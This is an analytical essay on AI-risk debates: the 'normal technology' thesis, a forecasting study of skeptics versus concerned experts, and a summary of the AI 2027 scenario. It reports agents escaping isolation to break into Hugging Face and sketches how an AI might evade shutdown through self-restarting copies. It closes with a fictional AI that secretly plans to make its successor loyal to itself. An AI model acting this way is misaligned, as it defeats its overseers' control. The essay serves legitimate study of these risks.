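In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed the world, rather than a separate species that will decide its own future. Their argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades because a new capability has to pass through several stages before it changes much.

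| Stage | Example from law | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A company trains a better language model | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Innovation | A firm turns the model into a legal research tool | The tool must be reliable as well as capable |
| Adoption | Lawyers start using the tool | People need time to learn it and to trust it |
| Diffusion | Law firms reorganize and courts change their rules | Institutions, laws and professional norms change slowly |

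The law-firm example, which comes from Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review one another's work, shows why impressive test scores can mislead. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides Narayanan prepared for the World Bank, points out that an AI passing the bar exam is a feat of invention, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. The slides also cite Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology to keep growing for decades.

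Electricity is the historical model for the argument that AI will spread slowly. Factory owners at first replaced the central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

The later stages can also slow the earlier ones. *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of Waymo's self-driving cars, which have been in development for twenty years. Engineers needed data from real roads to find failures they had to fix. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra restates the argument as two delays: developers must wait for real-world data to accumulate, and people may not want to be test subjects while a system still has bugs. The argument applies better to cars than to mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without real-world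 testing.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI that improves itself would not escape these limits, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI and it cannot remove them by redesigning itself. For example, a drug that an AI discovers in an afternoon still needs clinical trials. They therefore say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view.

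They also consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. In their view, human ability comes from tools as well as brains, and AI is one of those tools. They accept that computers can far surpass people at chess, where huge amounts of calculation help, but think few real tasks are like this. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If both predictions are right, an AI attempting a takeover would find it hard to outmaneuver a government.

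### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor still hold the theory but have become more impressed by the technology. In May 2026, they and three colleagues used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to examine Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916. They objected that the "single prompt" was thousands of lines long and that simple operating systems are common student projects. But they agreed that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck.

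That summer Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do AI research, the ability that matters most for a sudden acceleration in AI progress. They asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave each question to an AI agent, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports that the same researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after trying them on poor data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

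Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this, and also that their own well-known views could have influenced the work. The result still supports a distinction between tasks with checkable answers, where they agree that AI is improving fast, and open-ended tasks, where it is not clear what success would look like. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a computer can check the proof, but Claude and Alpöge had no such check for deciding which ideas to pursue.

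Amdahl's law gives a way to calculate how much this matters for the speed of progress. Suppose AI does half of the work in AI research a hundred times faster, while the other half takes as long as before. The research then takes 0.5 + 0.5/100 = 0.505 of the old time, so it goes only about twice as fast. If AI speeds up 99% of the work by the same factor, the research goes about fifty times as fast. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks would fit equally well with a world in which much of the work is hard to automate and with the first few months of a much larger acceleration.

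In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit to study these bottlenecks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, so they are not skeptics about capability timelines, and may never have been. But they expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit the pace of transformation more than the technology will.

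### Resilience instead of prevention

Slow adoption explains why AI might not suddenly take everyone's job, but it is a much weaker reason to expect safety. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, their May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about the economy but not about the risks. They concede that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt it.

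Kapoor and Narayanan's answer is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. After the first computer worms spread, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their software and learned to repair it faster, and nobody restricted access to computers. To defend against biological attacks, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

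Kapoor and Narayanan think that keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands would work worse than building resilience. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas the basic techniques of AI are public and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to stop the spread would need ever wider powers over what people can build and publish. If its controls failed, society would face the danger all at once and unprepared. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have been bad at building resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate.

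This argument is persuasive about human criminals, but proponents of high risk worry mainly about an AI that acts for itself. Such an AI need not wait for adoption either. In Christiano's scenario, the trouble starts inside an AI company, before any law firm or hospital has bought the product. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so does not seem particularly hard.

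The break-in at Hugging Face, by agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate, counts against that reply. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that OpenAI was careless and that Hugging Face's survival shows resilience. But if control were easy, one of the world's leading AI companies should have managed it. A few months' delay might also be more useful than they suggest, since Christiano wants only months to a year to protect the companies' work from theft.

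### How fast AI is spreading

The evidence for slow adoption is much stronger than the evidence for limited ability. In slides that predate the agents of 2026, Narayanan noted that 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He put the gain in labor productivity at between 0.125% and 0.875%, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time people spent working with it. Two years into the era of AI agents, Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, wrote that people were still adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

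Economists expect this pattern to continue. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, modestly above official forecasts of 2.0% or less. Yet economists gave, on average, a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, so they were not generally assuming that AI would stall.

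Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, economists forecast economic growth of 3.5% a year by 2050. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%, and attributed about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. These would be large changes, but the US economy grew at comparable rates after the Second World War. The experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

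AI may already be better at programming than some respondents expected. In the survey's "slow" scenario for 2030, AI can do half of all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Agents are now near that level, four years early, though an ability counted in the survey only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

Measured effects on jobs are mixed and mostly small. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, and in August 2026 they put the gap between these workers and their peers at 19% in *No Widespread Displacement*. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study that found a similar fall but no strong link to whether a firm had adopted AI. In spring 2026, Thompson found average growth in total output, US unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some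 jobs that seemed easy to automate. According to Futurism, Marcus has argued that AI won't take anyone's job anytime soon, a claim with more evidence behind it than his claims about mathematics.

None of this can refute a view like Hubinger's. An economist could think AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still give 2.5% as the median growth rate, because the median falls within the other 90% of possible futures. Slow adoption lowers the risk only to the extent that the danger depends on adoption, for example if an AI needed to be running banks and armies before it could take over.

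### Present harms

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, object to the whole subject of existential risk from AI. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), they and two colleagues described a language model as a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. They warned about its energy use, the prejudices it absorbs from the web, and people's readiness to mistake fluent text for understanding. When the open letter of March 2023 called for a pause, they replied that its imagined future risks drew attention away from exploited workers, data taken without permission, and the concentration of power in a few companies.

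The critic Paris Marx makes a similar argument. At a talk for Marx's new book, *Hyperscale*, Wennerberg asked why activists worried about extinction and people protesting against data centers have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the story of AI destroying humanity.

The events of 2026 showed that the parrot comparison is a poor guide to what AI can do. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis could not have been repetition, because nobody had written one before. Claude may or may not understand the proof, but a takeover would not depend on that. The list of present harms has held up far better, but it does not rule out extinction, since a company that exploits its workers this year could still lose control of its models in five years.

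In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi surveyed more than 10,000 people in the US and Britain to test whether warnings about existential risk distract from AI's immediate harms. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured only opinion, so Bender and Gebru could still be right that money and politicians' time go to the wrong problem. Even if the warnings serve AI companies' interests, they could still be true.

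Not all of these critics want to be on Narayanan and Kapoor's side. Marx might applaud Narayanan's advice in his slides to worry about unchecked capitalism rather than superintelligence. But Kapoor and colleagues also criticize people who defend existing institutions against any disruption, such as those who resist self-driving cars. Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, rejected the label "normal technology" in a November talk to a California State University audience, published as Watters (2026), *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. Someone who wants schools to refuse AI can hear "normal" as advice to accept it.

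### Losing the argument about capability

A person can drop every claim about AI's limits and still doubt that AI will cause human extinction. In his post of September 10, 2026, Marcus asks readers to suppose that he is wrong and that machines are already superintelligent, want to take over, and can't be unplugged. He says someone would still have to explain how motive and superintelligence would lead to the death of every human. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt so far, but finds that part of it weak and unconvincing.

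This position is consistent because a p(doom) combines two judgments, how likely superintelligence is to arrive and how likely it is to kill everyone if it does. Suppose a skeptic gave superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving by 2040 and, if it did, a 2% chance of killing everyone by then, for a total risk of 0.1%. If the proofs of 2026 persuade the skeptic that the chance of arrival is 60%, the risk rises to 1.2%. That twelvefold increase ought to bother anyone, but the risk cannot exceed 2% unless the skeptic also changes their mind about the danger. Skeptics who insist that the proofs change nothing are therefore mistaken, as are proponents who think the proofs settle the matter.

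Marcus doubts that people at AI companies know much about how the world works outside their technical field, but as a cognitive scientist he is no better placed to judge a war between humans and machines. Proponents would also answer his demand for a detailed story with their chess comparison.

More importantly, his question covers only the death of every person, so it leaves out a permanent takeover that people survive. He already worries about the power of a few AI companies, so he has less reason than most skeptics to dismiss the possibility that those companies could lose that power to their own AI systems.

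## What the two sides disagreed about when they argued for eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute spent April and May 2023 trying to find out why careful people disagree so much about AI risk. It used an adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The two sides had already spent four months trying to persuade each other in the 2022 tournament, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

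The new project had only 22 participants and covered one topic, and it barely changed their views either. Rosenberg and colleagues subtitled their 2024 report "Exploring the Potential and Pitfalls of Adversarial Collaboration". Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the journal version in Risk Analysis in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle that refers only to the method's "limits".

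### Who took part and how far they moved

The eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all explained their low forecasts well in the tournament. For the concerned side, the Institute started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project. It then widened its search to find AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. It expected all eleven concerned participants to have forecasts above 10%, but two of them started at 9% and 4%.

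Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The catastrophe could be either extinction or the million-year collapse that the Institute defines by world output and population. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. An AI takeover might therefore count, and so might a virus that a terrorist could not have engineered without AI.

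The Institute asked for three to ten hours a week and paid by the hour. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Skeptics had extra reading, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and could attend three question sessions with AI risk experts. Most of the argument took place on an online forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a call with someone from the other side, where they had to summarize each other's views before looking for questions that might settle their disagreement. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls.

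| | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move toward the other side. Five of them raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typo. One skeptic doubled a very low estimate because most other people's were higher. No concerned participant raised a forecast, and three of the six who lowered theirs were reacting to politics rather than to the debate. The project's arguments therefore account for only part of the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20%.

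Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap. The two sides might have failed to understand each other, expected different things to happen by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about something more basic than AI.

### Whether they understood each other

Some readers of the tournament's results had suspected that superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying about AI, and others that the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. To test these suspicions, the Institute asked everyone at the end of the project for the three best arguments on each side.

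Each side's summary of the other's arguments largely matched what the other side had said. Concerned participants knew that skeptics thought killing everyone is hard and extinction would require many things to go wrong. Skeptics knew that concerned participants feared instrumental convergence, fast progress and reckless competition. The clearest mismatch was that skeptics also attributed to the concerned side the precautionary argument that people should prepare for terrible outcomes even if they are unlikely. Concerned participants rarely listed this argument, since most of them did not think the outcome was unlikely.

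The summaries are decent evidence that ignorance of the other side's views was not the main problem. The report calls this evidence "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems fairer. The researchers judged the summaries themselves and did not ask participants whether they felt understood. Seven skeptics and six concerned participants were satisfied with the opposing group, but some people on both sides complained of being misunderstood.

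Ending without agreement is also not unusual for an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Unlike those scholars, who could often run an experiment together, the participants in 2023 could mostly only talk.

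### Measuring what would change a mind

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger question. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. The Institute chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the risk of catastrophe if it happened. The Institute then calculated what their estimate of the risk should be if the event did not happen.

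It ranked the questions by value of information (VOI), which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. A question scores well if its answer is uncertain and would make a large difference. Let U be an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 and C the event in the crux:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

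P(U|C) is the probability of catastrophe if the crux happens. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much better a forecaster would expect to score with the new probability p than with the old probability q, if p is right. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The Institute chose logarithms because it thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

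The report's own example is a forecaster called Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show behavior aimed at copying itself and avoiding shutdown. If that happens her estimate will be 28%, and if it doesn't her estimate will be 15.7%. These figures are consistent, because the two possible estimates average out to her present one:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 9.8% + 10.2% = 20%

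With base-10 logarithms, D is about 0.0080 if the event happens and 0.0027 if it doesn't. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives a VOI of about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would have a VOI of 0.217 for her. This crux provides about 2% of that maximum, which is about as good as the concerned group's best questions.

Skeptics have less room to change their minds. Suppose someone at 0.1% thought there was a 20% chance that events would raise their estimate to 1%. Those cases alone would contribute 20% × 1% = 0.2% to the risk, which is twice their overall estimate. The highest chance they can consistently give is 10%, because 10% × 1% = 0.1%, and even then they would have to be certain of avoiding catastrophe in every other case. During the project, one skeptic told an opponent that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change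 the skeptic's own forecast, almost certainly upward. The skeptic then realized that the forecast might already be too low and raised it tenfold.

### The strongest cruxes and the surprisingly weak ones

Most of the questions that mattered to one group did not matter to the other. For each group, the table gives the median probability that an event would happen by 2030, followed by the median estimate of existential risk if it happened and if it did not. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they need not average out as Alice's numbers do.

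| Event by 2030 | Chance: skeptics; concerned | Skeptics' risk: if yes; if no | Concerned group's risk: if yes; if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5%; 30% | 1%; 0.02% | 28%; 16.7% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20%; 40% | 0.75%; 0.19% | 25%; 25% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3%; 20% | 0.10%; 0.10% | 6%; 32.4% |
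| Two major powers officially declare war on each other for at least a year | 2%; 11.5% | 0.20%; 0.12% | 40%; 18.9% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5%; 5% | 0.10%; 0.10% | 2%; 23.8% |
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 1%; 25% | 1%; 0.10% | 25%; 22.8% |

The skeptics mainly wanted to know whether extinction was physically feasible and whether AI would seek power, while the concerned group wanted to know whether anyone could solve alignment. One of the events that would have reassured the concerned group most was the creation of a language model guaranteed never to describe violence, whatever the input. It would have shown that researchers understood language models far better than they did in 2023, which mattered to the group much more than violent text itself.

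Six questions had no value to the median person in either group. One was whether US economic growth would average 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Participants pointed out that the US had grown that fast in the late 1990s, and many saw no clear connection between growth and extinction. Others were whether the government would require testing before companies release a model, whether AI would divide Democrats from Republicans, and whether AI could write published review articles and top-ten apps by itself.

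The two remaining questions are more surprising because both sides considered their subject, instrumental convergence, important. One was whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing instrumental goals. The other was whether at least 40% of a panel from fields such as evolutionary biology and neuroscience would accept the theory. The wording may partly explain the results. Ume, on the concerned side, thought such behavior was easy to demonstrate, and the skeptic Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to show it. Skeptics who ask for real-world evidence evidently mean something more alarming than a few laboratory examples.

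### The best shared crux

A question can teach two people a great deal and still leave them as far apart as before. The Institute therefore also calculated value of discrimination (VOD), which measures how much the answer would be expected to narrow the disagreement between two people:

VOD = disagreement now − (w × disagreement if C happens + (1 − w) × disagreement if C does not happen)

The disagreement between two forecasts a and b is D(a, b) + D(b, a). The weight w combines the two people's probabilities for C by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The two people should end up closer together if the VOD is positive and farther apart if it is negative.

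The report illustrates this with a different Alice, who puts AI doom at 60%, and Bob, who puts it at 1%. They agree that doom would be 60% likely if AGI arrived, but Alice gives AGI a 99% chance and Bob gives it 1%. If AGI arrived, they would no longer disagree. If it didn't, Alice would stay at 60% and Bob would fall to 0.4%, so they would disagree slightly more. Their odds for AGI are 99 and 1/99, whose geometric mean is 1, so w is 50%. Learning whether AGI arrives would reduce their expected disagreement from 1.281 to 0.765, so the VOD is about 0.52.

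No real question came close to this. The best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources effectively, and evade deactivation "in the wild". Counting its quick and hour-long versions together, this was the most useful crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of one skeptic with one concerned participant.

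Learning whether the finding occurred would be expected to remove about 5% of the disagreement between the median pair. These were Blake, a skeptic who put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which combine to about 22%. If it happened, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, widening the gap. If it did not, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap would be expected to shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. They get that figure by applying the 5% from their logarithmic scale to the original gap. Weighting the two possible gaps by their probabilities gives about 21.7.

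Most of the expected agreement would therefore come from the finding not appearing. Each person's forecast already averages over both outcomes, so if Blake and Yael had given the finding the same probability, the expected gap between them in percentage points would not have shrunk. It shrinks because Yael thinks the finding is more likely than Blake does, and would be reassured if years went by without it.

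Concerned participants disagreed about whether the finding would be bad news. Ume would have lowered an estimate of 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous AI clever enough to pass such a test would hide its abilities, so one that displayed them was probably aligned. Other concerned participants would have raised their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points. Two skeptics, Gus and Kim, would have raised theirs to 5%, Kim from 0.02%. The 5% reduction is typical of the pairs, but the same question would have removed 23% of the disagreement between the skeptic Flint and the concerned participant Riley.

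The question about alignment researchers would have pushed the median pair about 10% farther apart. Riley, the proponent in that pair, would have been greatly reassured if those researchers had halved their estimates, but thought it more likely that they would not, which would have mildly alarmed Riley. Claire, the skeptic, would not have reacted either way.

### How far to trust the conditional forecasts

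The 5% figure applies to one question at a time, so events before 2030 could together explain more than that share of the disagreement. The Institute did not ask what people would think if several surprising things happened at once, even though an AI that can evade shutdown is also more likely to be able to improve itself.

The answers were also unstable. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 37% if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030. When participants spent about an hour on almost the same question, the median was 17%, so the disasters now lowered their estimate instead of raising it. Their individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The Institute discarded only 13 of 647 sets of forecasts (2%) as contradictory or implausible, but consistent forecasts can still be poor.

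People are not always good at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would change their estimates only a little, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because politicians had started paying attention. With only eleven people on each side, chance may also explain much of the ranking. When the Institute drew repeated random samples from each group, a few of the top questions stayed near the top, but the order of many others was mostly noise.

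### The next thousand years

The two sides disagreed less when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. Both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100. A survey suggested by one participant covered the consequences of such "powerful AI".

| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
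| Powerful AI causes extinction that neither people nor AI intended | 0.01% | 3% |
| People use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Widely used AI, no disaster, median well-being above 8 out of 10 | 13.5% | 38% |
| Widely used AI, no disaster, median well-being between 4 and 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not widely used | 20.4% | 4% |

Well-being here means how people in the median country rate their own lives, which was 5.7 in 2020–2022. The concerned group gave much higher probabilities to both extinction and a wonderful future, while the skeptics put more of their probability on a world similar to today's. The groups differ partly in how much they expect AI to change anything, so it is misleading to call the concerned group pessimists and the skeptics optimists.

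The median skeptic gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI within the next 1,000 years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Severe harm meant extinction, the loss of half the population, or median well-being below 4. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* drew its main lesson from this result, that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe. But the category includes a miserable surveillance state as well as extinction, so the similar totals do not show that skeptics expect the same disaster later. The two groups also differed greatly on timing. The concerned group put 35% on severe harm before 2100 and 4% on the rest of the 1,000 years, while the skeptics put most of their probability after 2100.

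The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. In follow-up calls and written comments, skeptics explained why powerful AI might exist for centuries without taking over. An AI that beats people at 95% of cognitive work may still need them for the rest, just as self-driving cars have struggled with rare situations. Robots may lag behind software, AI may run out of useful training data, or people may decide not to use it widely. Some expected humans and AI to merge gradually, which would not fit the question about displacement. Not everyone thought displacement would be bad, so the 405-year gap reflects disagreement about how soon AI will become that powerful more than about whether it will cause harm.

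The two groups disagreed about how likely it was that world output would, in some year by 2070, exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and the highest skeptic was below the lowest concerned participant. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Across both groups, ten people thought it would mean a higher risk, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four thought it would make no difference.

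Vincent and Stella, both on the concerned side, would have drawn opposite conclusions from growth that fast. Vincent would have put the risk at 60% if it happened and 13.9% if it didn't, because AI that can transform an economy has much in common with AI that can end the world. Stella would have put the risk at 1% if it happened and 19.8% if it didn't. The rules excluded growth produced by AI outside human control, so Stella thought such growth would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

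### What counts as a good reason

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The skeptics trusted superforecasters, and the concerned trusted alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated such a change as a sign of new evidence, rather than planning to follow the crowd.

Learning that others have changed their minds is persuasive only if one respects their reasoning. Of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven would not have changed their estimates at all if those researchers had changed their minds. Gus explained that if the researchers' thinking was unconvincing now, there was little reason to follow it later. The concerned group was somewhat more willing to learn from superforecasters, but still valued its own experts far more.

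A call between Wesley, a concerned participant, and Blake shows the reasons for this distrust. Wesley compared humanity to the driver of a car with a stuck accelerator. Nobody can say exactly how the driver will crash, but it is sensible to expect a crash. Blake replied that forecasting extinction by 2100 was like predicting that the car would crash between mile 1 and mile 1.1. Blake also stressed that the world is complicated and that reality often fails to follow a theory. Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" Wesley argued that if nobody can predict what will happen, there is no reason to assume that people survive in nearly all of the unpredicted outcomes.

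Blake's position was harder to defend at this point. Blake agreed that present safeguards seemed insufficient and was unsure that people would invent better ones in time, but still put the risk at about one in a thousand. Wesley could not see how these views were consistent. They are consistent if Blake is confident that extinction would take much longer than a century, or that something unforeseen would interrupt it, but the first reason is a claim about speed and the second is mostly trust in the historical record. Wesley's side has the opposite weakness. Its theory is that most possible futures are fatal, so it needs some evidence that the real future resembles a random choice among them.

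The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the others. The Institute inferred the differences in worldview from conversations, without measuring them, after its other explanations had left much of the gap unexplained. It also noticed that skeptics spent longer on their forecasts and met more deadlines, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. Both ideas are speculation about 22 people. A better test would be whether the same people also divide over theoretical arguments on subjects unrelated to AI.

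### Which cruxes had come true by December 2026

Most of the questions do not close until 2030, but events have already settled one of them, if its wording is taken at face value, and changed the outlook for several others.

| Question, in substance | 2023 chance: skeptics; concerned | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is responsible for solving one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20%; 10% | Met on a plain reading |
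| AI can reliably write bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines | 70%; 65% | Close, but "reliably" is hard to establish |
| Unprompted, an AI creates a better AI programmer and puts it into use without permission | 2%; 10% | Partly approached: AI speeds up AI research, but at people's request |
| Most people who have thought carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5%; 5% | Not met |
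| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3%; 20% | Looks unlikely |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 5%; 12% | Moving the other way |

Two of the five alignment researchers, Christiano and Soares, were still warning of catastrophe in 2026. So the other three, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, would probably all have to halve their estimates for the answer to that question to be yes. The concerned group would have found this mildly alarming.

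AI security incidents in 2026 involved hacking, deception and the unauthorized use of resources, which brings the conditions in the power-seeking questions, and part of the condition in the METR question, much closer to being met. But METR or a similar project would also have to conclude that models can plan their own replication and evade deactivation in the wild. It is unclear how hard that is. An AI might rent servers from several companies so that its copies could restart one another, or it might do something much harder, such as breaking into secure data centers and hiding there. The question left the evaluator to decide what counts as evading deactivation effectively. If the concerned group was right about how likely such a finding was, the median skeptic should expect to learn more than a hundred times as much from this question as they thought in 2023.

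The mathematics question covered the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems from David Hilbert's 1900 list, and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. AI would count as responsible for a solution if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers agreed that prompts to an AI system had identified the key pieces. The Riemann hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem, so the proof by Claude and Alpöge qualifies unless the panel credits Alpöge with the key pieces.

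The skeptics had considered AI solving such a problem twice as likely as the concerned group had, and neither side expected it to raise their estimate of the risk. The median skeptic said it would make no difference. The concerned group's median estimate was lower if AI solved such a problem (20%) than if it did not (23.75%). The proof therefore doesn't show that these skeptics' forecasts were wrong.

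Both sides could still reasonably react more strongly than they said they would. Their ten-minute forecasts were about a solution at any time before 2030, and one that arrived more than three years before that deadline is stronger evidence of fast progress. This matters most to skeptics such as James, who thought 2100 was too soon for AI to have killed everyone. The proof gives them reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but no new reason to think it would want people dead.

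## What AI 2027 predicts and the dispute over its model

In *AI 2027*, published on April 3, 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) committed to a specific story, told in detail and often month by month, with human extinction at the end of one branch. The two sides in the 2023 debate had exchanged probabilities without having to commit to a particular story. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and Thomas Larsen at MIRI. Eli Lifland is a leading competitive forecaster, Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

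### The scenario up to the vote

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2025, AI agents can order a burrito but bungle many other tasks. OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research, hoping that each model will help build the next one sooner. In 2026, the Chinese government starts pooling its companies' research, and AI begins to replace some workers, especially junior programmers.

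In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that its new model, Agent-2, might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. Chinese spies steal the model in February. In March its successor, Agent-3, becomes a superhuman coder, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. In July the company releases a cheaper version and announces that it has achieved AGI. By September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person.

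| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's AI | Algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a capable but scatterbrained assistant | 1.5 times as fast |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, nearly as good as the top research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 times |
| August 2027 | Improved versions of Agent-3 | 25 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher | 50 times |

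Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could reward honesty only where someone could check the answer. Its goals are to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it treats its other instructions the way a profit-minded executive treats regulations. OpenBrain has asked it to design the next model, so it plans to make that model loyal to Agent-4 rather than try to escape.

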